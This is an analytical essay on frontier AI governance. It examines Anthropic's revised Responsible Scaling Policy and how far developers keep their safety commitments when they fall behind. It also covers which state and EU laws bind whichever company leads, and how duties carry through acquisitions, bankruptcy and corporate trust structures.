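Anthropic's framework used to contain a much firmer rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, except when a rival had already created a serious danger.

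Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

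The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for AI that could greatly accelerate research. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own promises concern effort and openness rather than that result. They cover ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and a published report with outside review.

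Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

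The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and show the unredacted version to staff with regular clearance. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, although it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

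A promise to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, which lists three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it does |
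| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The policy treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which suggests that the company was close to this level by October 2026, although METR used a later baseline period than the policy does.

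The other half of the first condition, a clear lead, is much harder to meet, and Anthropic has never held one on Epoch AI's index. The second condition requires strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards, which outsiders seldom have. Anthropic therefore makes no promise in the appendix to delay when it is level with a rival whose precautions are weak or unknown, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on a company to hurry.

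Critics objected mainly to the loss of the firm rule. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

An Anthropic employee defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is correct, but Anthropic would previously have paused by default unless a rival's behaviour gave it a reason not to, whereas it will now pause only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably careful.

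Whether the weaker commitment is worse depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old one. A strong pledge misleads the people who rely on it if the company would abandon it under pressure, so a weaker one that the company keeps may be more useful. But the old rule gave employees, customers and governments a definite standard to hold Anthropic to. Without it, they have to judge each decision separately.

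Anthropic has since exceeded its minimum obligations at least once, when it announced a six-week delay in November 2026 that the appendix's rule for a clear leader did not require. The company has also continued to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### Does falling behind make a company less reliable?

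There are good reasons to expect a developer that falls behind to weaken its voluntary commitments. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the weakest teams take the greatest risks when each team knows only its own ability. A trailing company also has less money for work that does not improve its models. However, developers' actual behavior fits this expectation less neatly.

| Company | Lapse or loosened promise | Position at the time |
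|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reportedly withheld promised computing power (by May 2024) | First place |
| Google | Late model card (March–April 2025) | First place |
| OpenAI | Added a clause about rivals (April 2025) | One day from retaking first place |
| xAI | Missed its framework deadline (May 2025) | Two months from nearly reaching first place |
| Anthropic | Dropped its firm promise to pause (February 2026) | Behind OpenAI |
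| Z.ai | Still had no framework 17 months after the Seoul deadline (July 2026) | Outside the leading group |

Most of these cases involve companies at or near the top. That may be because journalists and campaigners watch them more closely, so a small developer could break a promise without anyone noticing. Still, leading the field does not guarantee good conduct, and a company may rush a release to take or keep the lead.

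Anthropic's revisions show how easily the pattern could mislead. The company changed its policy four times between October 2024 and February 2026, each time while another developer ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Some changes loosened the policy. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

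All four of Anthropic's revisions came when it was out of first place, but this is weak evidence that it loosens its rules when it is behind. It was out of first place for about 85% of the period from February 2024 to June 2026, so four revisions at random times would all have fallen on such days about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

Only two signatories of the joint pledges have clearly dropped back after coming close to first place, and their safety grades moved in opposite directions. As xAI fell further behind in the year to July 2026, its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute dropped from D to F. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure for deciding about release when a risk threshold is crossed. Meta was just as far behind that July, but its grade rose from D to D+, it moved from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking, and its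 safety framework had become more detailed.

xAI is one of two cases of a change in ownership. SpaceX bought it in early 2026, between the two sets of grades, so the purchase may have contributed to the decline. It cannot explain the missed deadline, which came nine months earlier. SpaceX signed the Accord that September, so the sale did not end every commitment.

The other case is Inflection, one of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later and published no framework by the Paris deadline. Wang and colleagues scored it at 37%, while the other six original signatories all scored at least 67%. It was also the only one of the seven that did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions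 about its progress.

Nobody graded Inflection before the deal, so we can't measure whether it declined afterward. It seems to have kept its promises only in writing after losing the people who could carry them out, but several companies that had not lost their staff got the same score. Only Inflection and Google got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams.

Three companies, Meta, xAI and Inflection, have fallen behind or changed hands. Even if all three had become less reliable, that could be chance, since three coin tosses all land heads one time in eight. A proper test would need the same researchers to grade companies repeatedly, before and after many more such changes.

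### What would a new leader have promised?

Companies differ from one another much more than any one of them has changed so far. The table covers ten companies that could be among the leaders, though current forecasts put some of them many years away. "None known" marks companies that the Future of Life Institute did not grade and that have no publicly known framework.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 | Published safety framework |
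|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | Yes, as xAI | Yes | Yes, from xAI |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | Yes, as Zhipu AI | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | No | No | None known |
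| Reflection AI | No | No | No | None known |

If Meta took the lead, all the joint pledges would still apply to the leader, but the leader's framework would be weaker. Meta's framework is graded C-, compared with B- for Anthropic's and C+ for OpenAI's. Outsiders would also have less information about the leader, because Meta's grade for sharing information is D+, compared with B+ for Anthropic.

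SpaceX would keep two of the three joint pledges and a framework, so its coverage would look similar on paper. Given the institute's findings about its safety staff and thresholds, much more would be missing in practice. The Accord's external auditor could matter more at SpaceX than anywhere else, because the company has fewer internal checks.

Microsoft has a framework but has not agreed to the Accord's audits. In May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and xAI, to let American officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements in 2024. If Microsoft took the lead, government testing could therefore continue, but the leading developer would no longer be committed to independent audits.

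If a Chinese developer took the lead, almost nothing in the three joint pledges would apply to it. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but has not published the framework they require. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed separate safety commitments from a Chinese industry association in December 2024, and Chinese law covers some of the same ground. The Future of Life Institute attributes the companies' ratings largely to that regulation rather than to their own safety leadership. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released open-weight models, so even a strong new promise to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

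The three start-ups have made no comparable public promises, although their founders include people with long experience of safety work, such as Ilya Sutskever. His company, Safe Superintelligence, may well be careful, but it has published no thresholds that outsiders could check it against.

Any of these companies could adopt a framework after taking the lead. Copying a competitor's text would take days, but putting a framework into practice takes longer. xAI published its final framework 15 months after signing the Seoul commitments, while the median company lead since GPT-4 has lasted 78 days. A newcomer could therefore gain and lose the lead before finishing its framework.

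## Which safeguards bind whoever is in the lead?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover any developer above a certain size, so most of their rules would still apply if one large company overtook another. But a start-up that reached the frontier with little revenue could avoid the strictest American duties for nine months or more, and one that also used little computing power could avoid almost all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have company structures meant to outlast their managers and investors, but each structure binds only the company that has it.

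### What different safeguards apply to

| Applies to | Example | If another company takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A named company | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | It stays with the old leader |
| Any company above a threshold | California's SB 53 | It covers the new leader once that company passes the threshold |
| A model | EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | They cover whoever puts such a model on the European market |
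| Infrastructure | American export controls on AI chips | They affect anyone who needs the chips |

Controls on infrastructure can reach a new developer before other safeguards do, because the developer needs chips before it has a model or any customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, but it had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. Such controls would miss a developer whose method needed few chips.

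### How the laws decide whom to cover

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines this as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is under its control or shares its owner.

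California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it, which makes a formerly voluntary commitment enforceable. But a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

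New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must also register with the state, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury.

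The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its abilities or its reach, for example if many European businesses use it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
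| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue for the strictest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No test |
| Main duties at the top level | Publish and follow a safety framework | Register and publish a safety framework | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
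| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

A $1 million fine is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, while 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. New York planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's attorney general did, however, announce an AI unit in November to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

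The laws also start to apply at different points in a model's life. The EU's rules apply once a developer places a model on the European market, and they exclude research and testing before then. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, and large developers must send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. SB 53 therefore covers some unreleased models that public rankings leave out.

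Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). How long the state laws will last is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court or Congress. By early November 2026 Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems, according to 張's Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

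### When a newcomer reaches the frontier

DeepSeek has already come close to the front with a model below all of these thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens.

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the US threshold. The later reasoning training added relatively little compute.

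Suppose a start-up takes first place in March 2027 and sells its model in California, New York and Europe. It had no revenue in 2026 and earns $900 million in 2027. Its duties depend on how much compute it used.

| Training compute | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | None as a frontier developer | Basic documentation and copyright duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
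| 5 × 10²⁵ | None as a frontier developer | Full systemic-risk duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports at once; safety framework and New York registration from January 2028 | Full systemic-risk duties |

The American revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the start-up would lead for nine months before it needed a safety framework, and could easily lose first place in that time. Until then, its transparency and incident duties would also be hard to enforce, because California's fines apply only to large frontier developers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the New York attorney general's powers are similarly limited.

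EU duties would apply sooner. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will pass that threshold. The American duties would also apply sooner if the start-up had a rich owner. If Google controlled it, for example, Google's revenue would make the start-up a large developer from the beginning. A minority investment without control would not have this effect.

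The brain-like method that Steven Byrnes expects would fall even further below the compute thresholds. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the new method needed a thousandth of that, it would use 2 × 10²², which is less than the 10²³ that the European Commission's guidelines treat as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Regulators would have to identify such a system by its capabilities.

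New York's AI law originally covered some cheap models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original test for large developers as $100 million of spending on compute for frontier models. That version also covered some models distilled from a larger one (trained on its answers) if the compute cost more than $5 million. The current definition relies on training compute alone.

### Which duties pass to a buyer?

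If a company buys a developer outright, the developer usually remains the same legal entity, with the same legal duties. The buyer's revenue then counts toward the developer's size, so a small developer may immediately become a large one. Voluntary commitments are less protected, since the buyer can appoint new directors and change the commitments.

A buyer can instead purchase only the model, the staff's equipment and the records. Under American law, the buyer generally does not take on the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to, though courts make exceptions, such as when the new business is just the old one under another name. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as one that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Someone who buys finished weights has done neither. The definition does not make clear what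 obligations the buyer has if it releases the model with minor changes.

European rules focus on the company that places a model on the market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It is unclear whether a buyer that changes the model less than that takes on the provider's duties. A licence-and-hiring deal like Microsoft's with Inflection doesn't raise this question, because the old company still exists and keeps its duties, although the people who could carry them out have left.

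Under its rules before going public, Anthropic had to notify its trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust could then try to stop the deal through the directors it had chosen.

### Who controls the weights after a bankruptcy?

When an American company reorganises under Chapter 11 bankruptcy, its managers usually stay in charge under a court's supervision. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes control and sells the company's property to pay creditors. An AI developer's most valuable property could be its model weights, and any directors chosen to protect its mission would lose control of them.

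The creditors may have mixed interests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that can pay only for leased equipment. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic failed after borrowing, Broadcom would be its supplier, lender and shareholder at once. Owning the leased machines would not make Broadcom the owner of the weights stored on them.

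Some safety law continues to apply in bankruptcy, because a trustee must operate the business in line with state law. In *Midlantic*, a 1986 case about toxic waste, the US Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon property in violation of a state law that protected the public from an identified hazard. A regulator might argue that dangerous model weights deserve similar treatment, but this is untested.

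The bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is a closer parallel. After the company filed in March 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy, and many states objected to the sale of genetic data. The winning buyer, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, promised to keep the company's privacy policies. So a promise can survive bankruptcy if a court and regulators press for it. But American bankruptcy law, which provides for a privacy ombudsman, has no equivalent for AI safety.

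A developer's partners may keep access to its models no matter who buys the company. American law generally lets licensees of trade secrets or copyrighted work keep using them after the owner goes bankrupt. Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so a buyer of the weights might not have sole control of them.

Safety records have patchier protection. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years anything it removes from its published documents, but has no special provision for a developer that closes. The EU requires most developers based elsewhere to appoint a European representative, who must keep a model's technical documentation for ten years. This documentation would preserve a basic description of the model and its tests, but probably few of the notes and failed experiments that a successor would find useful.

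### Company structures that outlast their founders

Anthropic divides control between its trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can remove the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, puts the trust's share of the board at four of seven directors. According to Anthropic's October filing, the seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

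Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It can influence decisions to release models mainly through the directors it chooses.

| | Founders' share | Trust's share |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | 50.1% of general votes | Election of most directors |
| When it ends | After fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days | No fixed date, but a large enough vote can change the trust |
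| What follows | The board moves to staggered three-year terms | Directors must still follow rules on the company's public benefit purpose |

The conditions for the founders' share come from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which adds that the share follows the public shareholders' votes if most founders cannot agree. *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters report, describes what happens when either special share is gone. Staggered terms let shareholders replace only about a third of the board each year, which slows a takeover.

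Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better protected against outside investors than against the company's own founders and employees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes rules under which a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of voting stock for certain decisions, and Rijo reports that they lose it if they join a competitor.

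OpenAI's structure gives more formal power to one body. Since the company's reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all of its directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a model's release. But the foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it gains from commercial success. At first, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which made it less independent than the arrangement suggests.

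OpenAI's history shows the limits of formal control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority, but it could not make its decision last when nearly all the staff were ready to take their know-how elsewhere.

These structures protect a company's mission but not its rank. If Anthropic fell to sixth place, its trust could continue for decades but would have no authority over the five companies ahead. The trust could still help keep a careful company in existence and ready to recover, but even with an excellent board, the company couldn't train a frontier model without enough money.

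### Who would keep a failed developer's knowledge?

Outside bodies can keep using safety knowledge after the company where it originated closes. METR's staff, for example, would keep the experience they gained at Anthropic even if Anthropic failed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers, so its staff can compare weaknesses that no single company sees.

New York is setting up a similar institution at Binghamton University. 張 reports that it will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. The state plans to involve more than 80 researchers and give them access to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. If these researchers review every large developer's framework, they will gain experience that would otherwise be scattered among competitors.

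Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This can spread a warning quickly, but a newcomer may not be a member, and the forum depends on the companies for money and information.

Confidentiality limits what any of these bodies can pass on. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state might therefore know how a failed developer lost control of a model, while the developer that replaced it would not. Starting in 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of incidents, but without identifying details, which an engineer may need.

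Software customers already have a partial solution called escrow, in which an independent party holds a supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. Developers could deposit test results, incident logs and monitoring tools with a government institute on similar terms. Depositing model weights would be much riskier, because it would create another copy to steal. Even a good archive would need experienced people to interpret it, so the institute would have to start working with the developer before the developer failed.

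### Do the rules protect today's leaders?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips improve, more ordinary models pass it. As methods improve, dangerous models may stay below it. The rate of software progress in Sytsma's model makes training about four times as efficient each year. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ 4² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴,

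which is below even the EU's threshold.

Critics also worry that such rules entrench the companies they are meant to regulate. A start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers, auditors and compliance department that a large company can. If the rules keep newcomers out, they could also prevent a more careful developer from replacing a careless one.

Current American laws do not fit that description well. They give small newcomers fewer duties than established companies, and a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. Lawmakers also narrowed them. They dropped mandatory independent audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to 張, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year before supporting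 it. They may have supported it only because they found the final version cheap to follow.

The entrenchment objection is stronger against possible future rules. A licence that took a year to obtain could stop a start-up from using a brief technical advantage, while an incumbent would apply early. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

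Regular updates would help keep thresholds current. The European Commission can amend its threshold and designate individual models. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature each year, but lawmakers removed a proposal to let the attorney general adjust the definitions directly. A new threshold in California could therefore take longer to pass than a typical lead has lasted.

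Lawmakers could instead apply the strictest duties to any model with particular dangerous abilities, whatever its training compute or its developer's revenue. Those duties would then cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train and exempt a large but harmless one. But someone would have to test a newcomer's model to find out whether the duties applied. Public institutes could run these tests for free if the law gave them access before release.
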